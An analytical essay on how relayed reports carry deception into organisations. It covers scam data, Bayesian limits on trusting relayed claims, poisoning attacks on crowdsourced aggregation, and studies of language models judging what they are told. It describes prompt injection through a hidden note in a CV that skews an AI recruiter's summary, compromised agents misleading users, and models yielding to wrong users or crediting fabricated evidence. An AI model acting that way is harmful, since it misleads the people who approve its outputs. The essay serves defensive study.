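In 2020, more than half of UK authorised fraud losses came from scams that redirected a payment meant for someone else, such as a house deposit on its way to a solicitor. By 2025, their share had fallen to just under a quarter. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed. In the other scams, such as fake investments and romances, the customer pays the person she means to pay, but for a false purpose. Losses from these rose 35% in a year to £437 million, according to UK Finance. A name check can't detect them, so the bank depends more on what the customer says the money is for.

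It is less clear whether authorised fraud as a whole is growing. UK Finance's total rose 19% in 2025. But *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a Frontier Economics study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that monthly losses over the main instant-transfer system were about 21% lower in the year after refunds became mandatory in October 2024 than in 2023. Both can be true because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, and Frontier Economics by when the scam happened. Victims of investment scams can take years to realise they were defrauded, so many recent scams are not yet in Frontier's data. Its figures are therefore least complete for long-running frauds, which give a criminal the most time to coach the victim.

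UK Finance expects investment-scam victims who believe in the payee to go ahead whatever warnings they see. This is the industry's judgement rather than a measurement. A plausible reason is that people who think they are doing the right thing often discount information that conflicts with that belief, according to the summary of the regulator's research in IMLPO's *Why behavioural science may be the missing piece*. That research, PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, suggests that banks might do better by aiming warnings at riskier payments and considering when to show them. For example, a bank could warn a customer while she is still deciding to buy, as well as when she pays.

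Coaching is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested warnings inside a mobile banking app, but participants in an online experiment have not spent weeks with someone who told them what the bank would say. Stronger interventions give a better idea of how hard it is to persuade a coached victim. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud can call the police to speak to the customer. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8 million in 2025, so it clearly works on some people, but firms told the FCA that it can fail when the customer is still under the fraudster's influence. If a police officer sometimes cannot persuade the customer, a message that the fraudster has told the victim to expect will probably fail more often.

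Banks also can't count on the fear of losing money to make customers answer carefully. The PSR (2026) reports that, for claims covered by its rules over the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back 88% of the money they lost, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. Stricter rules might make some people more careful, but customers who are sure a payment is safe don't expect to need a refund.

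### What a report loses and gains when someone passes it on

Deceived people sometimes have doubts that never reach the system. Roberts (2026), in *Why scams still succeed*, reports research by Australia's Commonwealth Bank in which 30% of scam victims first suspected something was wrong but went ahead anyway. Their payment instructions would have looked the same as those of customers without doubts. The facilities manager's ticket likewise left out that she had never spoken to the caller before.

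Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how much of this kind of detail people leave out. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some people listened to a one-minute economic forecast and then recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall and came in reliable and unreliable versions, which differed in things like the speaker's confidence, credentials and evidence. To encourage faithful retellings, the researchers paid people more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Other participants heard either an original or a retelling and said what it predicted and how reliable it seemed.

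Switching from the low forecast to the high one moved people's answers about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations if they heard the originals and by 0.88 if they heard a retelling, about a third less. The corresponding effect for reliability fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90%. Nearly every retelling included the prediction, but only about a third indicated how reliable it was. Lack of time doesn't explain this, because the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30% of those mentioned reliability.

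Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so, by similar amounts. This helps an adversary, whose report usually has no evidence supporting it, and hurts people with good evidence. A receiver who responded by distrusting all relayed reports would hurt those people further, since their reports already seem weaker than they should.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, the participants remembered how reliable the forecast was and considered it as important as the prediction, but it did not come to mind while they were speaking. Even when the researchers paid them equally for both kinds of information, they lost about 70% of the information about reliability, compared with 30% for the prediction. The gap disappeared when text on the recording screen reminded them to include both. Graeber and colleagues also found in a large collection of everyday English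 conversations that people asking for information almost never ask how reliable it is.

Ticket forms don't usually have a field for the source of a claim either. One labelled "How do you know this?" might have prompted the manager to mention the phone call. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants passed on forecasts without anyone rushing them or telling them what to say.

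Software drops the same sort of detail. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports passing texts through 100 successive AI retellings. Places, organisations and central figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifying phrases quickly vanished. Asking the model to present the final version to a human reader raised the average number of surviving details only from 8.7 to 8.8. No ticket goes through 100 retellings, so the total loss is not a guide to ordinary use, but the order in which details disappear is more relevant. A summary of the manager's ticket would probably keep the lift firm and the loading bay, but if she had written "a man on the phone says", that might be the first thing to go. Hu likewise found that automatic summaries often lose the label "unverified".

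A relayed report also gains the standing of the person who passes it on, as the lift story gained the manager's. Graeber and colleagues did not test this, since their participants held no position that would make listeners trust them. A colleague who doubted the manager's ticket could ask who told her about the lift crew, but an agent that has only the ticket and her name may have no way to ask and no reason to suspect that the information came from someone else.

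### When a manipulated agent misleads its own user

In this chain, the AI agent itself can deceive the employee. Suppose the recruitment tool in David C's example follows the note hidden in a CV and gives the hiring manager a confident summary of the applicant's strengths. She agrees with it and clicks "approve". The company's software records this as an authorised employee's decision, and the agent that arranges contracts and building passes acts on it. Her approval looks like independent support for the applicant, but she based it on a summary that the hidden note had shaped.

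Many designs require human approval before an agent does anything serious. This safeguard assumes that the human has a fair chance of noticing when the agent is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 people who did realistic work with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks. In one task, a hidden prompt in a CV changed the ranking of job candidates. In another, a tampered questionnaire skewed a medical report, and in another, an altered tool raised the price of a travel option so that users would pick its competitor. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

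They also compared three kinds of warning. People noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with a notice at the start of the session, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. Fewer could correctly say what the attack was (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert).

The alert helped most when checking was easy. It raised the rate at which users noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task and from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for handling email, where users had more to review. An alert can appear only if other software has already flagged the output as suspicious, so an attack that gets past that software will reach the user without an alert.

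People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these as signs of a well-run system. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

With only the opening notice, people with technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues emphasize this "expert's paradox", but the groups had 69 and 114 people, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

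The comparison between warnings has a more serious problem. The paper says random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits only the second set of numbers. If the groups were not random and balanced, something besides the warnings may explain part of the difference between them. The 8.6% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is low even though the study counted people who were merely unsure. But participants in a paid online study had less at stake than a real hiring manager, and they might have checked more carefully at work.

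The experiment measured only whether people noticed and did not follow their approvals into another system. The last part of the loop, where software acts on the approval as if it were independent, is therefore an inference from how such systems are built.

### What it costs to deceive someone

An attacker who targets a help desk needs a convincing caller and may have to pay for one, while an attacker who manipulates an agent doesn't have to talk to its user. *Social Engineering Attacks on IT Helpdesks*, a guide on the developer site DEV Community, says that in February 2026 a criminal group was recruiting people with particular kinds of voice and offering up to $1,000 for each successful call. This is a single figure from a weak source, but it gives a rough idea of the price a synthetic voice would have to beat.

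Suppose a program with a cloned voice could make a help-desk call for a dollar. If one call in 500 worked, each success would cost $500, half the top rate for a human caller. But a help desk that received dozens of odd requests in a week would probably warn its staff, and the success rate would fall. Cheap calls would be most useful to an attacker who could spread them over many organisations that do not tell each other about suspicious calls. The saving at any one help desk depends mainly on how often a cloned voice convinces someone, which cannot be inferred from the recruiter's price.

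In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection company BioCatch says scam attempts rose 62% in 2025 across nine UK financial institutions, and that criminals are using AI to personalise and automate their attacks. The 62% covers scams with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI. BioCatch also has a commercial interest, because it sells products to stop scams.

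People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they would resist deception. CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reports that most people believe they could spot an AI-generated scam. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants who were confident that they could identify problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, while less confident participants noticed 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those attacks came through compromised agents, so the result may not apply to phone calls that use cloned voices.

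## How much a relayed report should count

When the manager's ticket about the lift crew arrives, the building's agent needs to estimate how likely the crew is to be real. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule combines the prior, which is how likely the claim was before anyone reported it, with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the report, which convert to a probability called the posterior.

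*Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (Schum, 1989) treats judging a human source as a cascaded inference, a chain of steps that each carry some doubt. A relayed report adds a step, because the manager who relays it may be honest and careful and still pass on someone else's lie.

### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

Let *h* be the chance that the manager files the ticket when a crew really is coming, and *f* the chance that she files it through an honest mistake when no crew is coming. Let *q* be the chance that an adversary secures the ticket whatever the truth. If the claim is true, the ticket can arrive because the adversary secured it (probability *q*) or because he did not and she filed it in the normal way (probability (1 − *q*)*h*). The same reasoning applies if the claim is false, with *f* in place of *h*. Dividing the two totals gives:

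likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q*)*h* + *q*] / [(1 − *q*)*f* + *q*]

The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least *q*. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/*q*, however honest and careful the manager is. A caller like the one in the example would not bother to plant a claim that was already true. Leaving out that case lowers the numerator to *h*, so the limit still holds.

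Suppose *h* is 0.9, *f* is 0.01 and the prior is 1%. Without an adversary, the ratio is 90 and the ticket raises the probability of a real crew to 48%. If *q* is 0.05, the ratio falls to about 15.2 and the probability to about 13%. The adversary would then have caused roughly three-quarters of such tickets.

A *q* of 5% is probably far too high for an ordinary office building. At 0.1% the ratio would be 82, almost as good as with no adversary. The effect of *q* depends on how it compares with the manager's rate of honest mistakes. Once *q* is larger, making her more accurate helps very little. In the example, eliminating her honest mistakes would raise the ratio from 15.2 to 18.1, while halving *q* would raise it to 26.

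An unlikely claim should also make the receiver more suspicious of whoever reports it. *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) models a police case in which a suspect has a 10% chance of being the mob's hitman. Two inspectors are each right 95% of the time if they are honest, but there is a 10% chance that both work for the mob and always lie. If both say the suspect is the hitman, Bayes' rule raises the chance that they are corrupt to 52%, because an honest pair would rarely report something so unlikely. If both say he is not, that chance drops to about 1%.

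The 180 people who tried this problem did badly. Of those who heard both inspectors clear the suspect, only 10% realised that deception had become less likely. Other participants heard the inspectors contradict each other, which rules out deception in this scenario, but they still put the probability of deception at 25% on average. People reasoned better once independent witnesses had also reported.

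### Several reports with one adversary behind them

Suppose three employees file tickets about the same lift crew. If their reports are independent, the agent can multiply the three likelihood ratios. If one caller would have deceived either all three employees or none of them, the agent must calculate the chance of receiving all three tickets by replacing *h* and *f* in the formula with their cubes.

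| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the crew is real |
|---|---|---|
| One report, no adversary | 90 | 48% |
| One report, *q* = 0.05 | 15.2 | 13% |
| Three such reports, treated as independent | about 3,500 | 97% |
| Three reports, one adversary behind all or none | 14.9 | 13% |

In the last row, the second and third tickets slightly lower the ratio, because three honest people would all remember to report a real crew only 73% of the time, while an adversary who controls all three always gets all three reports. With ten unanimous reports, the ratio would fall to 7.6. Complete agreement among people who sometimes forget to report can therefore be a reason for suspicion.

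A second report counts for much more if it comes through a channel that the adversary would have to capture separately. Two such reports, each with its own 5% risk, raise the probability to 70%. Tickets from the three people the caller deceived could not raise it that far, however many they filed. This fits Jones's lemma that a deception depends on how many of the victim's channels the deceiver controls.

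### When to act

Whether 13% is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm from acting on a false report and *L* the harm from holding back on a true one. If the report is true with probability *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C* from acting and *pL* from holding back. Acting does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a theft from the loading bay would cost £38,000 and turning away a real crew would cost £2,000, the agent should unlock the door only when the probability that the crew is real is above 95%. An agent that treats the three tickets as independent calculates a probability of 97% and unlocks the door, expecting to save about £900 compared with refusing. The correct probability is 13%, which gives unlocking an expected cost of about £33,000, compared with £260 for refusing.

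A weak report can still justify a cheap action. If the ticket were about a water leak, sending someone to look might waste £100, while ignoring a real leak might cost £2,000. The probability threshold for sending someone would be under 5%, so a single report that left a 13% chance of a real leak would be enough.

The owner might instead ask several language models to vet each ticket, but models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites shared training data and model families as reasons for this overlap.

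Knowing each judge's accuracy does not solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes the judges err independently assigns near-certainty to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for every judge. The paper also proves that adding judges may not help. In its model, each judge does better than chance, but sometimes most of them are wrong together, and the method treats their agreement as decisive evidence. A method that accounted for how the judges' errors were related would make almost no mistakes given enough judges.

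### Learning reliability from agreement

So far *h* and *f* have been given, but an organisation with many sources and few confirmed answers has to estimate them. A family of algorithms does this using how often the sources agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic version for patient records, where different observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer.

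*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps for yes-or-no questions. The algorithm estimates two probabilities for each source: that it says yes when the answer is yes (*h* in the formula above), and that it says no when the answer is no (1 − *f*). It starts with a rough guess at the answers, often the majority vote. It then estimates each source's two probabilities from those answers, uses them to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The more often a source agrees with the others, the more influence it gets. The recalculation multiplies the sources' probabilities together as if their errors were independent, so the model has no equivalent of *q*.

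This often works well. In simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that the method had the lowest error of the three it compared when up to 40% of annotators were adversarial. Some of these tests use weak adversaries, though. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) replaced some annotators' labels with random ones, or with the opposite label on yes-or-no tasks, and found that all the methods tolerated a small number of such annotators. These adversaries are weak because people who answer at random do not support one another, and someone who always gives the opposite answer is easy to correct for.

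### How colluding or deceived sources defeat the algorithm

Suppose five sources answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Two are honest and get 90 right each. An adversary controls or has deceived the other three, which give the wrong answer every time. The majority vote is then wrong on all 100 questions. When the algorithm scores the sources against that vote, the three get 100% and the honest two get 10%. Because the honest sources now appear to be wrong 90% of the time, the algorithm treats their reports in the next round as good evidence for the opposite answer, so their correct answers make the false ones look more certain.

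An adversary with fewer sources can succeed by choosing when to lie. For example, five honest sources might each be right 80% of the time, while two colluders tell the truth on 95 questions out of 100. The colluders lie on the other five, where exactly one honest source has already made a mistake, and they repeat its wrong answer. A majority vote would get these questions right, by four votes to three. But the algorithm weights each vote by the logarithm of the source's odds of being right, which is about 1.39 for an honest source and 2.94 for a colluder. The true answer gets 4 × 1.39, or about 5.5, and the false one wins with 1.39 + 2 × 2.94, or about 7.3. In the next round, the colluders appear to have a perfect record.

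Miao and colleagues automate this strategy. Their attack chooses the malicious workers' labels to flip as many answers as possible while keeping those workers' estimated reliability high, so the workers agree with honest ones wherever an answer would be hard to overturn. Miao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and can see every honest label. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption about the algorithm. Their attacker practises on a substitute algorithm and also picks which items to label, favouring those on which honest workers already disagree. Dawid and Skene's method was a good substitute for other algorithms.

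Similar attacks work on numerical ratings. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used ratings of emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the raters were malicious, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 points.

Fake sources reduce accuracy much more when they agree with each other. Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, tested four algorithms on bookshops' listings of who wrote which book, adding fake sources for 100 books with known authors. When ten fake sources per book each named a different wrong author, accuracy stayed between 53% and 58%. When all ten named the same wrong author, it fell to between 1% and 23%. Accuracy collapsed roughly when the fake sources outnumbered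 the honest sources that gave the same correct answer, and the median book had only four of those honest sources.

Accuracy can also collapse without warning. On a yes-or-no task with about 20 honest votes per item, an algorithm called ACCU was 96% accurate with one fake account per item and 100% accurate with five, probably because it had learned to reverse the fake accounts' answers. With ten, its accuracy was zero. An owner who tested the system with only a few fake accounts would have concluded that it was very secure.

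These attackers control their sources and have to work to disguise them. An adversary who deceives honest people doesn't need to, because their accurate reports on everything else already make them look reliable. He has less control over what they write and may not manage to deceive enough of them, but when only one or two people report on a question, he needs to deceive very few. Having few reports is a weakness even without collusion. In the retail simulations, a simpler method that weighted annotators by how often they matched the consensus failed to mark down adversaries when each item had three votes, because each adversary's vote made up a third of the consensus used to judge it.

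### Defences, and what they assume

Some defences limit how much a few sources can move the result. Fang and colleagues divide the raters into groups, average within each group and take the median of the averages, so a malicious rater can distort only one group's average. They also propose removing raters with unusually large influence. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study the simpler rule of discarding the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the rest. They prove that this rule is the best possible for one standard measure of error when at most *k* experts are adversarial and their share is small enough, even if those experts know the truth and collude. But they also show that a small group can do serious damage in more general settings. The rule also needs more than 2*k* reports, so it can't help an agent with three tickets that may all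 trace back to one caller.

Others try to model the dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges who usually err together counts for less. Their method did better than older ones on three real datasets. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the people and models behind it share a persistent bias. Both approaches seem well suited to stable dependence, such as two models with the same training data. But if three employees who have never made the same mistake before receive the same deceptive phone call one afternoon, neither approach has a pattern of shared errors to learn from.

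Maguluri and colleagues rank sources by information from before the attack, such as a separate qualification test, so that no number of new accounts can outvote one established source. Accuracy stayed at 63% on the book data and 93% on the yes-or-no task however many fake accounts they added. But some of the older algorithms did better on the yes-or-no task when there were few fake accounts. The ranking also doesn't protect against a deceived manager, who has the history that a fake account lacks.

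*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows why some outside evidence is necessary when fewer than half the raters are reliable. An adversary can then create groups that behave exactly like the reliable group but favour different items, so the owner can't tell from the ratings alone which group is honest. She can find out by judging a few items herself. If she knows that at least a fifth of the raters are reliable, for example, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and she can compare each with her own judgements. The number of items she must check does not grow with the size of the dataset.

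This result is encouraging because it holds even when most raters are dishonest. But it assumes that the reliable raters' errors are independent, which is false when one caller has misled several of them. It also guarantees only that the selected items will be good on average. A single lie among thousands of correct answers would hardly change that average, but it may be all a thief needs. Organisations also check annotators with golden questions, to which they already know the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) acknowledges that collusion can defeat these too.

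### Why a good record does not reveal *q*

The manager's past tickets are good evidence about *h* and *f*, since they show how often she makes mistakes when nobody is deceiving her. They are much weaker evidence about *q*, which depends mostly on other people. *q* is the chance that someone tries to plant a particular claim, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of an attempt depends on what is in the loading bay. An owner could estimate the chance of success by paying testers to phone staff with false stories.

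Suppose the manager has filed 1,000 tickets and none was planted. If every ticket carried the same risk, that record would put *q* below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio would be over 300. But an adversary chooses when to plant a ticket, and in Axelrod's model he waits for high stakes. If only ten of the tickets came on nights when the bay held something worth stealing, only those ten are relevant. At the same confidence level, they are consistent with a *q* as high as 26%, which would put the ceiling below four.

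Reputation systems, which raise or lower trust based on past behaviour, have the same weakness. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes an on-off attack, in which someone earns trust and then misuses it, much as MI5 did through Pujol. It also describes whitewashing, in which a user with a bad reputation starts again under a new identity. An adversary who works through deceived employees hardly needs either method, because once a false ticket has ruined the manager's reputation, he can phone someone else.

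### What costless claims can convey

The caller pays almost nothing to say that a crew is coming. Economists call such costless claims cheap talk, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much they can convey. In their model, a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and corrected them, but the result stands.)

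For example, suppose a tenant reports how urgent a repair is, where every level from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the landlord chooses how strongly to respond. The landlord wants the response to match the urgency, while the tenant always wants it 10 points stronger, and each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they want. The landlord can't trust an exact number, because the tenant would exaggerate it. The tenant can credibly convey only whether the urgency is above or below 30. At exactly 30, he is indifferent between the landlord's response to "low", which is 15, and the response to "high", which is 65, since both are 25 points from the 40 he wants. If he wanted a response at least 25 points stronger than the landlord did, his report would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that cheap talk can be more informative when the two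 sides' preferences are closer.

The caller's interests are opposed to the owner's, and he will say that a crew is coming whether or not it is, so his claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. The manager wants roughly what the owner wants, so the theory supports believing her. But the theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender's interests, and here the claim comes from the caller, while the agent knows only the manager's interests.

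Reports can be more informative when lying takes effort or brings a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between cheap talk and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. For a relayed report, the effort or penalty has to fall on the originator, because the caller loses nothing if the manager is dismissed. If the agent accepted bookings for contractor visits only from an account registered to the lift firm, the real firm could book one in a minute, while the caller would first have to break into the account.

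## How well language models judge what they are told

An AI agent that reads the facilities manager's ticket applies Bayes' rule only if someone has programmed it to. Experiments are needed to measure how much weight its language model gives to what people tell it.

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the ability to judge the source and content of what one is told, and to accept sound claims and reject unsound ones. It differs from suspicion, because a model that rejected every claim could never be deceived, but nobody could correct its mistakes either. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues and measures this ability with two numbers that also help interpret other experiments.

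### Two measures: d′ and c

Suppose a user tells a model that its answer is wrong and asks for a different one. Let *H* be the share of cases in which the model yields when the user is right, and *F* the share in which it yields when the user is wrong. *F* is then the rate of false acceptance, and 1 − *H* is the rate of false rejection. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, turns these rates into two other numbers:

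d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2.3% about −2.

The formulas assume that each challenge gives the model some degree of conviction that the user is right. This conviction varies along a bell curve, with a higher average when the user is right, and the model yields when its conviction passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, d′, measures how well the model tells right users from wrong ones. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages is c. The model yields easily when c is negative and is reluctant to yield when c is positive.

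For example, suppose model A yields to 84% of users who are right and 16% of users who are wrong, which gives it a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Model B yields to 50% and 2.3%, which gives it the same d′ but a c of 1. The two models are equally good at telling right users from wrong ones, but B rejects half of the valid corrections it receives, while A rejects 16%. A test that counted only successful manipulation would leave out those rejections and make B look about seven times safer.

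An agent that sees only the text of the lift ticket has a hit rate (*H*) equal to its false-alarm rate (*F*), so its sensitivity (d′) is zero. A stricter prompt could therefore change only its response criterion (c).

### When a user insists

Basta and colleagues gave seven models exam questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept those that a model answered the same way four times. A scripted user then pushed for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong. The user never gave an argument, but disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand, or named a textbook without saying what was in it. The user named real textbooks when pushing for the right answer and invented ones when pushing for a wrong answer.

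| Model and message | Yields to a wrong user | Yields to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, named textbook | 14% | 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3B, claimed expertise | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3B, named textbook | 74% | 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, claimed expertise | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
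| DeepSeek-V3.2, named textbook | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro yielded to a user who was wrong in at most 25% of conversations, whatever the type of pressure. Mistral's three Ministral models yielded in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek in 55% to 97%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user merely asked it to double-check, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it yielded so often.

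Five of the seven models were more likely to yield when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four of the seven became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The models couldn't open the textbooks, but the citations should still have improved their judgement if they had recognised the real textbooks and distrusted the unfamiliar ones. More forceful wording had little effect. When users increased the pressure during a conversation, models were almost always most likely to yield at the first challenge.

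The GPT-6 results are encouraging, but a model can check a disputed exam answer by reworking the question, which it can't do with a claim that a lift crew is coming at nine. The questions a model got wrong may also have been harder than those it got right, which would affect d′ for reasons unrelated to judging people.

### Evidence that only looks sound

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested a more elaborate imitation of evidence in over a million trials with six models: three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two open models. Each trial showed the model a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated some quantity, such as the share of customers a start-up keeps, and asked it for a single estimate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied only how that source supported its number.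 It gave no support, described a sensible method, or described the same method and added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

In the start-up version, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A real interval from that sample would be about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width. In a marketing version, the source reported a p-value of 0.00003 from a test comparing two groups of seven regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two such groups, so the test could not have produced a p-value below about 0.0003. A public health version had an implausibly high correlation.

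Adding valid statistics to the description of the method moved the models' estimates further towards the dissenting source. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect. This figure excludes the effect of the method itself, which was sensible and deserved some weight.

The models could often spot the problem when they reviewed the claim on its own. They identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five of the six identified the implausible correlation in at least 75%, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. None identified the marketing error in more than 23%, so in that case they may simply not have known enough. (The review prompt also led them to criticise every valid claim, which is why Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.)

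Noticing the flaw in the thread didn't always help either. The five models that showed their written reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then planned to estimate 52% to 55%, close to the dissenting source's 49% and far from the others' figure of about 82%.

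Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models actively credit fabricated statistics, but another of their tests makes this less certain. When they asked which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the dissenting source 74% of the time if it only described its method and 90% if it added impossible statistics. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 97% to 84%. Opus, at least, seems to have chosen the source mainly because of its sensible method and despite the impossible statistics.

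The researchers also examined the two open models with probes, simple classifiers used to detect a property from a model's internal activity. When the claim stood alone, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics fairly well, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. In the four-source thread, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The information may still have been present in a form the probes could not detect, but the drop fits the models' behaviour, which seemed to stop reflecting whether the numbers were possible once the models had to combine several sources.

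An adversary can also improve fabricated evidence before using it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 invent 4,800 false claims based on news articles and write evidence for them. Playing different roles, the model drafted the evidence, criticised its authenticity and rewrote it. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence for this claim was a comment from someone surprised to hear it. After three rewrites, the evidence was a report attributed to Chile's national broadcaster that included interviews with local astronomers.

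Models then rated how strongly they believed each claim on a scale from 1 to 5. The polished evidence raised belief in false claims by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, it raised GPT-5's average score from 1.94 to 3.91, whereas the unpolished drafts lowered it to 1.72. The percentage is hard to interpret because a move from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100%, while a move from 4 to 5 is a rise of 25%. The change in GPT-5's score is clearer because it went from disbelief to belief. The experiment also included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and newer models have superseded all the ones tested.

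It is debatable how much of this was an error of reasoning. The prompt asked for a judgement based on the evidence provided, and the models could not look up the broadcast. Two human experts on misinformation rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible. Anyone who accepts that astronomers said this on national television should become more confident that it is true. The rewriting worked partly by inventing where the evidence came from. The share of evidence naming a major international news outlet rose from 0.8% to 26.5% over three rounds. The man who phones the facilities manager does the same when he gives the lift firm's name.

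Wan and colleagues also found that the evidence changed GPT-5's recommendations for 29% of 800 requests for advice. They built those requests from cases in which the evidence had already fooled GPT-5, so the rate for false claims in general could be quite different.

### Names, repetition and background text

The named source of a claim affects which claims language models accept. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, for example about someone's nationality. They measured how the models' answers shifted when they attributed each table to a different source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All the sources were invented, so the models were responding only to the type of source.

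Repetition overturned this ranking. When two copies of a table came from the same social media user and the conflicting table came from a government agency, all 13 models favoured the repeated version. They did so about as strongly when the copies came from two different users. But when the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the models still favoured the agency's table. They were apparently responding to the number of copies rather than the number of sources.

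This makes it easier for software to repeat Berlin's mistake of treating reports from one originator as independent evidence. An agent's prompt might contain the manager's ticket, an automatic summary of it and a reminder that quotes it, all based on one phone call. The agent could then give that call the weight of three. The experiment used small and medium-sized models that are now old, and it made them choose an answer without reasoning first. Newer models that have time to reason might notice the duplication.

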